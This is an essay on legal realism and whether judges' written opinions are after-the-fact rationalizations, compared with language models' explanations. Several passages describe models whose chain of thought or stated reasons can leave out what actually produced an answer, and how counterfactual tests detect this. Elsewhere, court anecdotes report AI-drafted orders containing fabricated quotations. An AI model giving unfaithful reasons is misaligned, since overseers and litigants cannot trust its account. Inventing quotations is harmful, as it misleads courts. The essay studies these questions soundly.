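# Legal Realism and the Charge That Judges' Opinions, Like Machine Explanations, Are Rationalizations After the Fact

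## The charge against judicial opinions and how it can be tested

Legal realism was a movement among American judges, lawyers and law professors, strongest in the 1920s and 1930s, who held that legal rules alone do not explain what courts decide. They opposed formalism, the view that judges decide, or should decide, cases only by applying legal rules to facts. Some realists went further and attacked judicial opinions themselves. They argued that a judge first reaches a result, often by what the federal judge Joseph Hutcheson called a hunch, and then composes legal reasons to support it. Such reasons are called post-hoc rationalizations.

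The charge gained a second use when people began to ask whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could decide legal cases. A model can give reasons for its answer, but critics of AI judges object that those reasons may not be faithful, meaning that they may not report what actually produced the answer. Some defenders reply with the parity argument, which holds that human judges' written reasons are no more faithful than a machine's, and that unfaithful machine reasons are therefore no ground for rejecting AI judges.

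### The decision and the opinion

A court's decision settles who wins and what the court orders, for example that a landlord must return a deposit or that a prisoner stays in prison. The opinion is the court's written reasons for that decision. Not every decision comes with an opinion. Trial judges rule on many motions in a single sentence, and American juries normally return verdicts without giving reasons. In a federal court of appeals, three judges usually hear a case, take a tentative vote in private, and leave one judge from the majority to write the opinion. That judge's law clerks, typically recent graduates who work in chambers for a year or two, often prepare the first draft. A judge who agrees about the winner but not about the reasons can write separately, and a higher court can uphold a decision while rejecting the lower court's reasons.

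The losing party reads the opinion to learn why it lost and whether an appeal is worth the money. Appellate judges read it for errors. Lawyers and judges in later cases read the opinions of higher courts as precedent, which lower courts must follow in similar cases. Journalists and scholars read opinions to criticize the court. Hardly any of these readers watched the judge make up her mind, so they rely mostly on the text, and it matters whether the text is a true account of how she decided.

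### Order, cause and sincerity

Someone who calls judicial opinions post-hoc rationalizations may mean that the judge composed the reasons after reaching the decision, that those reasons are not what produced the decision, or that the judge does not believe them. Proving one of these claims does not prove the others, though it is easy to assume that it does.

In an invented case, a tenant gives notice by text message, and her landlord keeps her $2,000 deposit because the lease requires notice in writing. The judge rules for the tenant. She writes in her opinion that an electronic message counts as writing under the state's tenancy statute, that the court of appeals read the statute this way in an earlier case about an email, and that this reading was correct. She could have arrived at this same opinion, word for word, in three different ways.

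In the first, the judge knows the email case, sees during the hearing that it also covers text messages, and announces the result on the spot. She writes the opinion a week later. The claim about order is true of her, but it doesn't discredit her opinion, because she based her decision on the email case and thinks that case is right.

In the second, she makes up her mind only after drafting the whole analysis. But the landlord was rude to her at the hearing, and if he had been polite, she would have found a text message too different from an email and ruled for him. She does not know this and would sincerely deny it. Only the claim about cause is true here, because her dislike influenced the drafting before she had decided anything. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence or law, usually without realising it, to reach a conclusion one already favours.

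In the third, she thinks the court of appeals misread the statute. A trial judge has to follow that court's reading anyway, so she works through the email case, concludes that it governs, and rules for the tenant on that ground. She sees nothing to gain from quarrelling with the court above her, so she adds that its reading was correct. She did reach her decision by following the precedent she cites, but she doesn't believe the reading she defends.

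Each claim needs different evidence. Dated drafts, or a judge's account of her working habits, can establish whether she reached the decision before the reasons. Sincerity depends on what she privately believed, which outsiders seldom learn unless they find a diary or a frank memo to a colleague. The parity argument depends on the claim about cause, because faithfulness concerns what produced the decision. A judge's own testimony is weak evidence for or against that claim, because she can be honest and mistaken, as the judge in the second history would be.

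### The counterfactual test of stated reasons

Researchers can test what causes a decision by changing one input to a case, seeing whether the outcome changes, and checking whether the stated reasons mention that input.

In a hypothetical test, a researcher writes 100 case files and copies each one, changing only the tenant's nationality, which has no legal bearing on the dispute. The same decider rules on all 200 files and gives reasons each time. The rulings differ in 20 of the 100 pairs, so nationality changed the outcome in 20% of them. The opinions mention nationality in 3 of those 20 pairs, a disclosure rate of 15%. In the other 17, the opinions omit a fact that changed the outcome.

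That reading assumes that nationality caused all 20 flips, and it may not have. A decider who sees the same file twice will sometimes rule differently, and language models in ordinary use also vary from one run to the next. The researcher therefore needs a control in which the two files in each pair are identical. If 8 in 100 control pairs flip, nationality caused only about 12 of the 20 flips, and the researcher can't tell which 12.

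A human judge who has read one version of a file will remember it, so researchers usually assign judges at random to one version or the other. Suppose 60% of the first group and 40% of the second rule for the tenant. Nationality then changed the rate by 20 percentage points, but the researchers have not seen any one judge change a ruling, so they cannot tell which opinions are unfaithful. If nationality pushed some judges one way and some the other, those effects would also partly cancel out in the total.

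Even a clean result leaves a good deal open:

- The 17 silent opinions prove an omission. They do not prove a lie, because the decider may never have noticed the influence, and they carry no information about whether the reasons came before or after the decision.
- The 80 steady pairs are not a clean bill of health. Nationality may have pushed there without pushing hard enough, and some other fact that the researcher never thought to vary may have settled them.
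- A mention is not always a disclosure. A judge who writes that she has disregarded the tenant's nationality has mentioned it, and if the outcome flipped because of it she was mistaken.

A researcher can also test the reason the judge did give by removing the email precedent from the file and seeing whether the tenant still wins. If she does, the result did not depend on the precedent. This suggests that the stated reason was a rationalization but does not prove it, because a judge with two good grounds for a ruling can lose one and rule the same way on the other.

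### What a language model writes and what it computes

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer adjusts those numbers to make the function better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and solve problems. To produce an answer, the software converts the text so far into numbers and uses a long series of arithmetic steps to calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Producing an opinion of two thousand words takes a few thousand repetitions.

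"The model's reasons" can refer to three things. The first is the finished opinion, which a litigant would read. The second is the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many models write before the final answer and that a developer may display, summarize or hide. The third is the internal computation, the arithmetic that produces every token in both texts. Whatever caused the answer passed through the computation, but it may not appear in the chain of thought. The chain can shape the answer because each of its tokens becomes an input to the next round of computation, but a detail in the case file can also shape the answer without the model ever mentioning it.

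For a human judge, the rough counterparts are the published opinion, her notes and private deliberation, and the workings of her brain. The three claims do not apply equally well to models. The order of reasons and verdict means little for a model, because the user can tell it which to write first. Even a model that writes its reasons first may have been nearly certain to reach a given verdict before it wrote any of them. Sincerity requires beliefs, and whether language models have any is disputed. Judges and models can therefore be compared most fairly on the claim about cause. The counterfactual test is easier to run on a model, because it can read the altered file with no memory of the original.

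### How far AI has entered the courts

So far, judges use AI mostly as an assistant. The best figures for the United States come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues. In December 2025, they sent a short questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals court judges, and 112 (22.3%) replied. Linna said in Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) that, to the team's knowledge, this was the first study of federal judges' AI use to use a random sample.

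More than 60% of the judges who replied had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, though only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Asked about tasks, 30.0% reported legal research and 15.5% reviewing documents. The tasks closest to judging barely register:

| Judges' own use of AI in their work | Share of 110 judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
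| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

In this survey, 1.8% is two people. The margin of error for the whole sample is about nine percentage points, which does not account for judges who did not disclose their use or who answered because the subject interested them. About 51% ticked a box stating that they do not use AI in their work, but fifteen of those judges had already reported using one of the listed tools at least rarely. Only six of the 51 appeals judges approached replied, so the survey has little data on the federal judges whose opinions carry the most weight as precedent.

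The figure for drafting may well also be too low because clerks do much of the drafting. When Jaitley and colleagues asked judges about others in their chambers, 39.8% reported that staff used AI for legal research, but some did not know what their staff used. Ho and Martin recount in *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026) that two federal judges acknowledged that people in their chambers had used AI to draft orders that contained fabrications. One of the judges had attributed invented quotations to the defendants. In unpublished interim guidance from July 2025, the federal judiciary cautioned judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI. It also asked them to check whatever AI generates, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays Reuters.

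*Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reports that judges' use of AI has risen sharply in Brazil, but data from the National Council of Justice show that only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose when they use it. In Los Angeles, half a dozen civil judges began testing a program that can draft tentative rulings, named Learned Hand after the American appeals judge. *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the judges must review and edit a draft before adopting it. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, objected that a draft that reaches a judge before she has taken a position "greatly influences" the position she takes. If he is right, the order the realists described is reversed in such a court, because the machine's reasons come first and help produce the decision.

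Courts disagree about whether writing the reasons is part of judging. Quebec's courts have jointly adopted guidelines that let judges use AI to correct or rephrase text they have already written, but not to determine the outcome or draft the reasons, according to Lee (2026) in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*. An Italian appeal court was more lenient with a judge in Oristano, Sardinia, who had left part of a chatbot's reply in a civil ruling. The chatbot had offered to word a paragraph in the style of a court ruling, in line with the chosen approach. UA.News' *Court in Cagliari upholds ruling containing fragment of judge's dialogue with AI* reports that the appeal judges upheld the ruling, holding that traces of a chatbot do not prove that the judge had handed over the interpretation of the law, the assessment of evidence or the final decision. Their holding answers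 who decided the case, but does not establish that the paragraph gave the reasons that had moved the judge. The losing company has taken the case to Italy's Supreme Court.

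## What judges and the legal realists said about how cases are decided

Judges were among the earliest to claim that judges decide cases first and look for reasons afterwards. The best-known admission comes from a trial judge, and people who cite it as evidence against judicial opinions tend to leave out about half of what he said.

### Hutcheson's account of the hunch

Hutcheson wrote *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929) after eighteen years as a lawyer and eleven as a federal trial judge in Texas. He recalls that as a young man he had a "slot machine mind" and thought that a judge matched the facts to a ready-made legal category and read off the result. When an older judge announced from the bench that he would brood over a difficult case and wait for his hunch, Hutcheson took it for a poor joke.

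Hutcheson explains how he came to work the same way by borrowing Judge Bridlegoose, a character in Rabelais who reads every paper in a lawsuit and then settles it by rolling dice, large ones for simple cases and small ones for hard cases. In simple cases, Hutcheson decides "more or less offhand and by rule of thumb". When a case depends on a fine point of law or fact, he goes through all the material he has, broods over it, and waits for a flash of understanding that connects the question to a decision. He searches the available legal categories for one that will support the result only after he has reached it. He calls the opinion an "apologia" for the decision.

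Hutcheson's main example is a patent case. One side argued that a device was an invention of the highest order, the other that it was merely a mechanical advance. He told the lawyers that he would read the briefs, the authorities and the record, and then wait a while to let his mind "hunch it out". One lawyer, who also worked by hunches, thanked him for admitting it, while the other looked impatient. When the hunch came, Hutcheson found that the device was an invention and that the defendant had infringed the patent, and he wrote an opinion supporting that result. He counts the decision as a success because both sides accepted it. Their acceptance is weak evidence, since a losing party may accept a ruling because an appeal costs too much, and it doesn't show that the opinion gave the reasons that had persuaded the judge.

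Summaries of Hutcheson's article often omit the reading that comes before the hunch and the checking that can follow it. In ship collision cases, he writes, each crew testifies in favor of its own ship. He reconciles what testimony he can, then replays the collision in his mind, placing each vessel where its own witnesses put it. If no version works, he keeps replaying the scene until he has a hunch about a different arrangement, which he then checks against the evidence. Such a hunch is closer to a historian's conjecture than to a prejudice.

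He argues that good judges ought to decide close cases this way, because nobody reasons well about practical matters without some impulse behind the reasoning. He says a lawyer follows only the hunches that lead to a win for the client, while a judge follows a hunch wherever it goes. He makes too much of this contrast, because a judge who dislikes a landlord without knowing it will also feel that she is following her hunch wherever it goes.

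In Hutcheson's account, the hunch has a soft limit. A judge has to appear reasonable, and if he can find no category that even seems to support his view, he "will feel uncomfortable". He may come close to inventing a category, but it has to fit among the older ones. This discomfort might well make him reconsider who should win. Yet Hutcheson adds that in hard cases judges do and should wait for a hunch, whether or not they can write reasons that will satisfy other lawyers. He remembers colleagues with excellent judgment whose decisions higher courts hardly ever affirmed for the reasons those colleagues had given.

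Hutcheson later thought that readers had taken his claim further than he intended. Ralli (2025), in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*, reports that in 1961 Hutcheson called his own title misleading to the uninitiated and denied that a judge may ignore applicable precedents merely because he thinks justice requires a different result. Ralli also points out that the word "intuition" has changed meaning. Many psychologists now use it for quick, effortless recognition of something familiar, whereas Hutcheson's hunch came slowly, in cases that familiar answers didn't resolve. Evidence about snap judgments therefore bears on his claim only indirectly.

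### The other witnesses

Hutcheson drew on two allies. One was Max Radin, a law professor, who had argued in 1925 that a judge hears a case, decides which way it ought to go, and then looks for a category of law that it will fit. On this account, the hard part for the judge is stating reasons that others will accept. Radin also argued that a judge's training, experience and general point of view make a result seem desirable. Much of that training is in law, so a judge's feeling that a tenant should win may itself come from thirty years of reading statutes and precedents.

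The other ally was Benjamin Cardozo, then chief judge of New York's highest court. He compared legal insight to a scientist's hypothesis and wrote that a conclusion often looks like a lucky find, however much work went into reaching it. He also repeated a story about an admired American judge who was asked how he formed his conclusions. The judge laughed and said that people would stone him in the street if they knew that, after listening to all the evidence and argument, he waited until he "felt" one way or the other. Cardozo commented that the judge had left out the preparation and the brooding. According to Ralli, Cardozo denied in 1932 that the hunch summed up the whole judicial process.

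*Law and the Modern Mind* (Frank, 1930) quotes in a footnote a private letter, written about a century earlier, in which the American judge James Kent described how he decided cases. He first mastered the facts, saw where justice lay, and then searched the authorities. A technical rule occasionally got in his way, but he "almost always found principles suited to my view of the case".

Kent's sentence can be read in two opposite ways. The law of his day may have been so loose that a learned man could support nearly any result, or the law may have so shaped his sense of justice that he seldom wanted a result it did not permit. We cannot tell which from the letter, because Kent does not describe what happened when he tried to find principles for the other side.

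### Doubts about rules and doubts about facts

Jerome Frank, a lawyer who became a federal appeals judge in 1941, built a general theory on this sort of testimony. He argued that people usually start with a vague conclusion and look for premises to support it, rather than reasoning from premises to a conclusion. If they can't find any, they drop the conclusion, unless they are arbitrary or mad. Frank saw no reason why judges should be different. He thought Hutcheson's description was approximately correct for all judges, though he added that legal rules suggest some hunches and help the judge check others.

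In a preface to a later printing, Frank complained that critics had lumped the legal realists together as a school. He divided the realists into rule-skeptics and fact-skeptics.

He named the law professor Karl Llewellyn as the leading rule-skeptic. The rule-skeptics doubted that the rules courts recite explain what courts decide, because rules and precedents usually leave more than one result open. In *The Bramble Bush* (1930), his lectures for law students, Llewellyn taught that a court may read an unwelcome precedent narrowly, as governing little beyond its own facts, and a welcome one broadly. In the invented case of the tenant who gave notice by text message, a judge can read the earlier decision about email as covering every electronic message or confine it to email. Lawyers would accept either reading as competent work, so the precedent alone does not determine who gets the $2,000.

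Frank offers an example from a study by a Professor Tulin. A drunk, speeding driver runs someone over, and prosecutors charge him with assault with intent to kill. Courts in Iowa and several other states required proof that the driver meant to kill, while courts in Georgia and several others required only reckless disregard for life. From the opinions, the courts appear to disagree about the meaning of intent. But the penalty for reckless driving was mild in Georgia and stiff in Iowa, so each court had chosen the reading that let it punish drunk drivers about as severely as the other did. Tulin's study is better evidence than a judge's confession because it compares what courts wrote with what their rulings achieved. However, states differ in more than their penalties, so the study does not prove that the penalties led the courts to their readings. If they did, the judges left out a reason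 that many readers would have thought respectable.

Frank counted himself among the fact-skeptics, who went further. Frank (1948), in *Say It with Music*, wrote the conventional view of a trial as a formula:

R × F = D

R is the legal rule, F the facts and D the decision. The multiplication sign only means that the judge applies one to the other. If the formula were right, a critic who knew R and F could check D and object that the judge had used the wrong rule, got the facts wrong, or misapplied the rule. But the judge was not there when the events took place. She hears witnesses who may have misseen, misremembered or misreported them, and she may mishear the witnesses, or trust one because of his manner. What enters the decision is her belief about the facts, so Frank rewrote the formula with SF, for subjective facts:

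R × SF = D

Two judges could try the same dispute over an unpaid promissory note, believe different witnesses, and rule for opposite sides, yet their opinions, as Frank remarked, would state the same legal rules.

A judge can also fit the facts to the result. As a young lawyer, Frank spent a week trying a case before an able judge, without a jury. The judge ruled against him on every doubtful question of evidence but then decided for his client, with strong findings of fact. A year later the judge explained that he had decided on the first day that the client was a hard-working woman who should not lose her property to a plaintiff with plenty of money. He thought the law favored the plaintiff but was unjust, "so I decided to lick him on the facts". Because the judge had given the plaintiff every ruling on the law, the plaintiff had nothing to appeal.

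If the story is accurate, that judge let sympathy decide the case before he had heard most of the evidence, then wrote findings to hide it. Frank thought this practice was usually unconscious or half-conscious rather than deliberate. He cited McLellan, a former federal trial judge who objected to a new rule requiring special findings in criminal cases tried without a jury. McLellan complained that judges either become convinced of guilt or don't, and then design the findings, "unconsciously, of course", to support the conclusion.

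### Why appeal courts can do little about the facts

Appeal judges can partly answer the rule-skeptics, because they have the same statutes and precedents as the trial judge and can write that she read a case too broadly. They cannot check her belief in a witness in the same way, because the transcript records the words but not the tone, the hesitation or the glance at the lawyer. Appeal courts therefore normally accept any finding that a reasonable person could draw from a substantial part of the testimony. In an example from Frank, one witness swears that he saw Mr. Brash hit Mr. Angry, and two others swear that Brash was with them all day and hit nobody. The trial judge may believe either account, and nobody on appeal is in a position to say that she was wrong. If she chose which witness to believe in order to reach the result she wanted, her opinion would show no error.

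Frank wrote in *Cardozo and the Upper-Court Myth* that probably no more than 6 per cent of cases are appealed each year, and complained that Cardozo had described the judicial process as though trials were not part of it.

Fact-skepticism also complicates the counterfactual test. Suppose a tenant's nationality makes a judge less inclined to believe her. The judge will write that her testimony was unconvincing, which may be an honest report of how it seemed. Her nationality influenced the judge before there was a finding to write down, and the finding looks like any other finding about credibility.

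Berger (2013), in *A Revised View of the Judicial Hunch*, draws on two bodies of psychological research to argue that intuition helps judges solve legal problems by bringing up parallels they might otherwise miss, but serves them poorly when they judge people, for instance whether a man looks trustworthy. If she is right, judges' hunches are least reliable on the questions that appeal courts are least willing to reopen.

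### Whether the realists thought judging arbitrary

Frank is the source of much of the realists' reputation for believing that anything can decide a case. He listed a judge's reactions to blonde women, bearded men, plumbers, a cough or a twang among the possible influences on a decision. He also cited a survey of thousands of minor cases in New York City's magistrates' courts between 1914 and 1916. One magistrate discharged one of 546 people charged with intoxication, while another found 531 of 673 not guilty. In vagrancy cases, the share discharged ranged from 4.5% to 79%, depending on the magistrate. The totals do not establish that the magistrates saw similar defendants, but differences among defendants could explain gaps this large only if cases were allocated very unevenly. Frank adds that the authorities stopped producing the comparative tables because they proved so disconcerting.

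The legal philosopher Brian Leiter argues in his essay collection *Naturalizing Jurisprudence* (2007) that Frank gives a misleading picture of the movement. On Leiter's reading, the realists agreed that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case rather than to formal rules. But most of them, including Llewellyn, thought that judges respond in regular ways, because they share professional training and know the customs of the trades whose disputes they hear. Frank and Hutcheson belonged to a minority that stressed the individual judge's personality.

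One of Leiter's illustrations comes from Herman Oliphant, another realist, who looked at promises not to compete. Courts seemed to enforce some of these promises and not others without any consistent principle. Oliphant found that they tended to enforce a seller's promise to the buyer of a business, but not an employee's promise to an employer. The opinions did not state this distinction as the rule, but it fit the outcomes better than the rules they did state.

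Frank's division of the realists partly supports Leiter. He wrote that the rule-skeptics expected to find, behind the "paper rules" in opinions, "real rules" that would let lawyers predict decisions. This project owed much to Oliver Wendell Holmes's definition of law as a prophecy of what courts will do. Llewellyn and others told Frank that he had underrated how far a common education and tradition make judges alike. Frank replied that these pressures do not go deep enough to make judges react alike to a particular witness. Llewellyn and the others could be right about appeals while Frank is right about trials.

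Leiter's reading defends judges against the charge of caprice, but it helps them less in the parity argument than it might seem to, because a judge can be predictable and still give unfaithful reasons every time. Oliphant's courts were predictable, yet their opinions left out the fact that best predicted the outcome.

Writers disagreed about how many cases the charge covers. The law professor John Dickinson objected that someone who knows the applicable rule can often predict the decision fairly safely without knowing anything about the judge's psychology. Frank (1931), in *Are Judges Human?*, answered that only a rash man would try this for most decisions. Cardozo thought the law settled nine-tenths or more of cases in advance. Frank was willing to accept something near that figure for appeals, where the facts are already fixed, but not for trials with conflicting witnesses. Hutcheson limited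 the role of the hunch to difficult cases. The testimony therefore gives little reason to call every opinion a rationalization, but more reason to suspect opinions in close cases and findings of fact wherever witnesses disagree.

### Discovery and justification

The standard philosophical reply to the realists comes from Richard Wasserstrom's *The Judicial Decision* (1961). Wasserstrom accepted that a judge may reach a result by a hunch, but argued that how someone finds a conclusion is a separate question from whether it is justified. The distinction was already familiar in the philosophy of science, where Ralli traces it to Hans Reichenbach in the late 1930s. A mathematician may guess a theorem in the bath, but other mathematicians judge it by checking the proof. Similarly, Wasserstrom held that Hutcheson had described how a judge discovers a decision, which implies nothing about whether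 the rules in the opinion justify it. A legal system can let judges find results however they like and still require them to discard any they cannot justify.

This is a convincing answer to the complaint about order. The judge in the tenant's case did nothing wrong by announcing her ruling from the bench and writing the reasons a week later, however she came to think of the email case.

Wasserstrom's argument does not answer the complaint about what causes decisions. Suppose a judge's unnoticed dislike of a rude landlord tips her decision, and she writes a sound opinion for the tenant. Wasserstrom can say that the ruling is justified, and he may be right. But the landlord wanted to know why he lost, and the opinion gives only a good reason why someone might have ruled against him. The comparison with mathematics also fails here, because nobody can prove both a theorem and its negation, whereas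 on Llewellyn's view a competent judge could often have written a sound opinion for either side. When that is so, the justification cannot explain why this party won, and something outside the opinion determined the result. A judge's premises are also less secure than a mathematician's, because she finds the facts herself and may do so with the result in mind.

Yet reasons can help cause a decision even if they didn't first suggest it. In a 2005 interview that Ralli quotes, the US Supreme Court justice Anthony Kennedy agreed that judges, like everyone else, make quick first judgments, and he saw nothing wrong with this so long as the first judgment is only a beginning. He said the judge must then put the reason into words, test it for logic, fairness and agreement with the law, and "go back and do it all over again" if it fails. Eric Runesson, a justice of Sweden's Supreme Court, has also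 written that a judge may abandon or adjust an intuitive view after structured reasoning. If judges work this way, the stated reasons help explain why the judge kept the initial result, and a judge who could not have found them would have ruled differently.

The more often judges give up a result because they can't find reasons for it, the more credit the opinion deserves. Some judges speak of opinions that "won't write", but neither Kennedy nor Runesson says how often this happens, and Kent's "almost always" suggests that it rarely happened to him.

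Novak (2018), in *The (Ir)rationality of Judicial Decision-Making*, also rejects rigidly separating discovery from justification, because he argues that intuition and reasoning are connected in every decision. He bases much of his argument on Carl Jung's theory of personality types and the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, a test whose validity many psychologists doubt. Kennedy's description of going back and starting again supports the same conclusion with fewer doubtful assumptions.

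Wasserstrom's distinction does not help determine whether a judge is sincere. The judge who beat a party "on the facts" could have written an opinion in which every step followed and the rule was good law, without believing the findings it relied on.

### Judges as witnesses to their own minds

All of this testimony comes from people who chose to give it. Frank writes that before Cardozo, no judge except Holmes had been similarly candid. Judges who simply worked through the rules had nothing to reveal, and those who ruled by prejudice had good reason to keep quiet, which leaves the judges who were proud of their intuition. Hutcheson assures his colleagues that they decide cases the same way he does, but his only evidence is his own observation, and he says himself that the impatient lawyer in his patent story had a different type of mind.

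There are also fewer independent first-hand accounts than there appear to be. Hutcheson quotes Cardozo, who was quoting the English political scientist Graham Wallas, who was quoting an unnamed judge. Frank quotes Hutcheson in 1930 and again in 1948. Radin wrote as a professor, and Frank was a practising lawyer when he published his book in 1930. When Frank defended the book in 1948, he was a judge on a court that, by his own account, had little to do with finding facts.

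The most serious weakness in these accounts, which the judges themselves concede, is that judges lose track of how they reached their decisions. Hutcheson writes that once a case is decided, the way to the decision becomes "wholly lost to view". He takes from Cardozo a remark by the psychologist William James that by the time we reach a conclusion, we have forgotten most of the steps that led to it. But if the steps are lost, Hutcheson cannot know that legal rules were not among them. A patent judge's sudden feeling that there is an invention could come from rapid prejudice, but it could equally come from years of applying patent law until the reasoning became automatic.

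Frank's remedy was more introspection. He hoped that judges would one day annotate their opinions with accounts of the personal experiences that had swayed them, and in a 1943 judicial opinion he wrote that a conscientious judge could discover his own biases and so nullify them. This is hard to reconcile with his view that the most important biases are often unconscious, since a judge can only annotate the influences she has noticed. Frank himself repeated the child psychologist Jean Piaget's warning that the less a person introspects, the surer they are that they know themselves. The same doubt applies to Hutcheson's confidence in his hunches and to another judge's confidence that she only followed the law.

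## Experiments comparing what moved judges with the reasons they wrote

The counterfactual test requires judges' stated reasons but does not depend on their memories of how they decided. Most researchers who experiment on judges have given them a short summary of a case and asked for no reasons. The law professors Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave judges a full set of case papers and asked for both a ruling and the reasons for it.

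### A war-crimes appeal with two defendants

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They adapted the case from the tribunal's real prosecution of Momčilo Perišić, once Yugoslavia's top general. Each judge worked alone on a tablet with two briefs, a statement of agreed facts, the trial judgment, the tribunal's statute and one earlier decision.

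The defendant had run an army that sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an armed group in Bosnia, and he knew that the group was killing civilians. A trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The only legal question on appeal was whether it was enough that he had knowingly given help that had a substantial effect, or whether he must also have directed that help specifically at the crimes. Both sides agreed that he had not done so, which meant he would go free under the stricter test.

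Spamann and Klöhn varied which precedent the judges received. Some received one that defined aiding and abetting as acts "specifically directed" at a crime, which helped the defense, while others received one that rejected this requirement. Neither precedent bound the judges, because the facts differed and the tribunal's remarks on the requirement were arguably dicta, meaning it had not needed them to decide those cases.

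They also varied the defendant. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who had expressed deep regret for the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who chaired a nationalist party and had told the trial court his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. Remorse can affect a sentence, but it has no bearing on guilt.

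Spamann and Klöhn print each judge's ruling and reasons in their *Online Appendix*, and a count of the rows gives these results:

| Judges who affirmed the conviction | Precedent helping the defense | Precedent against the defense | Both precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (conciliatory) | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 (41.2%) |
| Vuković (unrepentant) | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 (86.7%) |
| Both defendants | 9 of 14 (64.3%) | 11 of 18 (61.1%) | 20 of 32 (62.5%) |

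The rate at which judges affirmed differed by about 45 percentage points depending on the defendant, but by only three depending on the precedent. That three-point difference was in the wrong direction, since slightly more judges affirmed when the precedent helped the defense. Law professors whom Spamann surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant.

Three judges appear to have entered a reversal by mistake, because they wrote reasons for affirming. If we count those three rulings as affirmances, 14 of 15 judges affirmed Vuković's conviction and 9 of 17 affirmed Horvat's, a gap of 40 percentage points. If the defendant made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

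The reported number of judges varies. Spamann and Kloehn give 32 in an abstract of the 2016 article, which matches the appendix, but 31 in a later comparison with students. A seven-country study that reused the American data includes only 29, because its authors dropped two judges who might have seen both versions after their tablets froze, and one who wrote only that there was not enough time.

### What the judges wrote

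The written reasons almost never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Spamann and Klöhn say they never did, but one judge who affirmed Horvat's conviction mentioned his remorse in order to dismiss it, noting that Horvat had not condemned the crimes at the time, "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". Fourteen of the fifteen judges who had Vuković's case gave reasons, and none of them mentioned his party or his contempt for the tribunal.

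If the difference in defendants caused the gap, six or seven of the judges who upheld Vuković's conviction would have freed Horvat on the same facts. Nobody can tell which judges these were, but none of them disclosed that the defendant had influenced their decision.

The judges wrote mostly about the law, and their reasons show how a precedent can leave a judge room to choose the result. Twenty of the 32 discussed their precedent. Spamann and Klöhn coded ten of them as following it and ten as not following it. One judge who had the helpful precedent dismissed its language as dicta, "not necessary to the decision", and affirmed Vuković's conviction. Another, who had the hostile precedent, also called its language dicta, but wrote that "this dicta should be transformed into decisional law", and affirmed too.

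A lawyer could defend both judges, because the hostile precedent examined the question over more than twenty pages and the helpful one mentioned it in passing. Comparing judges who had the same precedent is fairer. All five judges who discussed the hostile precedent in Vuković's case followed it, but only three of the six who discussed it in Horvat's case did. One of the other three wrote that the precedent still required a substantial contribution to the crimes, and found none. Eleven judges are too few to prove a pattern, but the difference is what one would expect from Llewellyn's lectures on welcome and unwelcome precedents.

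It is less certain that sympathy produced the gap. Vuković's army supplied the forces besieging Sarajevo, while Horvat's supplied forces shelling Mostar, and 81% of the American judges later said that they had recognized names and places. Some may have brought memories of the war with them. The briefs also differed, with the prosecution in Vuković's case closing by urging the tribunal to show that generals at headquarters can be as guilty as soldiers, and the defense in Horvat's closing with his regret and a plea for people "forced by history to make difficult decisions". The experiment therefore shows that at least one of the differences between the two cases moved the judges and that they left it out of their reasons, but it does not show which one.

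### How a sincere judge can leave out what moved her

Nothing in the rulings suggests that the judges were hiding anything. Psychologists have known for decades that people can be wrong about the causes of their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered when the researchers asked.

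Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation infer what would plausibly have made someone choose as they did, much as an onlooker would, rather than finding the cause by introspection. A judge who explains her ruling in this way will name the kinds of reasons that judges are supposed to have. But the shoppers had no good reason to prefer one of several identical pairs of stockings, while a judge has good reasons from both sides' briefs. The experiment shows that sincere people can be mistaken about what caused a choice, but it doesn't measure how often judges are mistaken about their rulings.

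Dan Simon, who works on law and psychology, offered a more specific account in *A Psychological Model of Judicial Decision Making* (1998). In a hard case, a judge faces strong arguments on both sides. As she begins to lean toward one result, the arguments for it start to seem stronger and the arguments against it weaker, until the case looks much easier than it did at first. Simon called this coherence-based reasoning.

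He and the psychologist Keith Holyoak tested the idea on students who played the judge in a libel suit over a message posted on an internet bulletin board. Before reading the case, the students answered general questions, such as whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. After deciding the case, students on both sides shifted their answers toward whatever supported their verdict.

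If judges reason in the same way, a judge who recoils from Vuković will find the precedent that helps him less and less convincing as she reads, and by the time she writes that it is only dicta, she will believe it. Her legal reasons will have helped her settle on the ruling, but they would have looked different to her if Horvat had been the defendant. "Rationalization" describes this case poorly because it suggests that the decision came before the reasons. On Simon's account, the decision and the reasons keep influencing each other.

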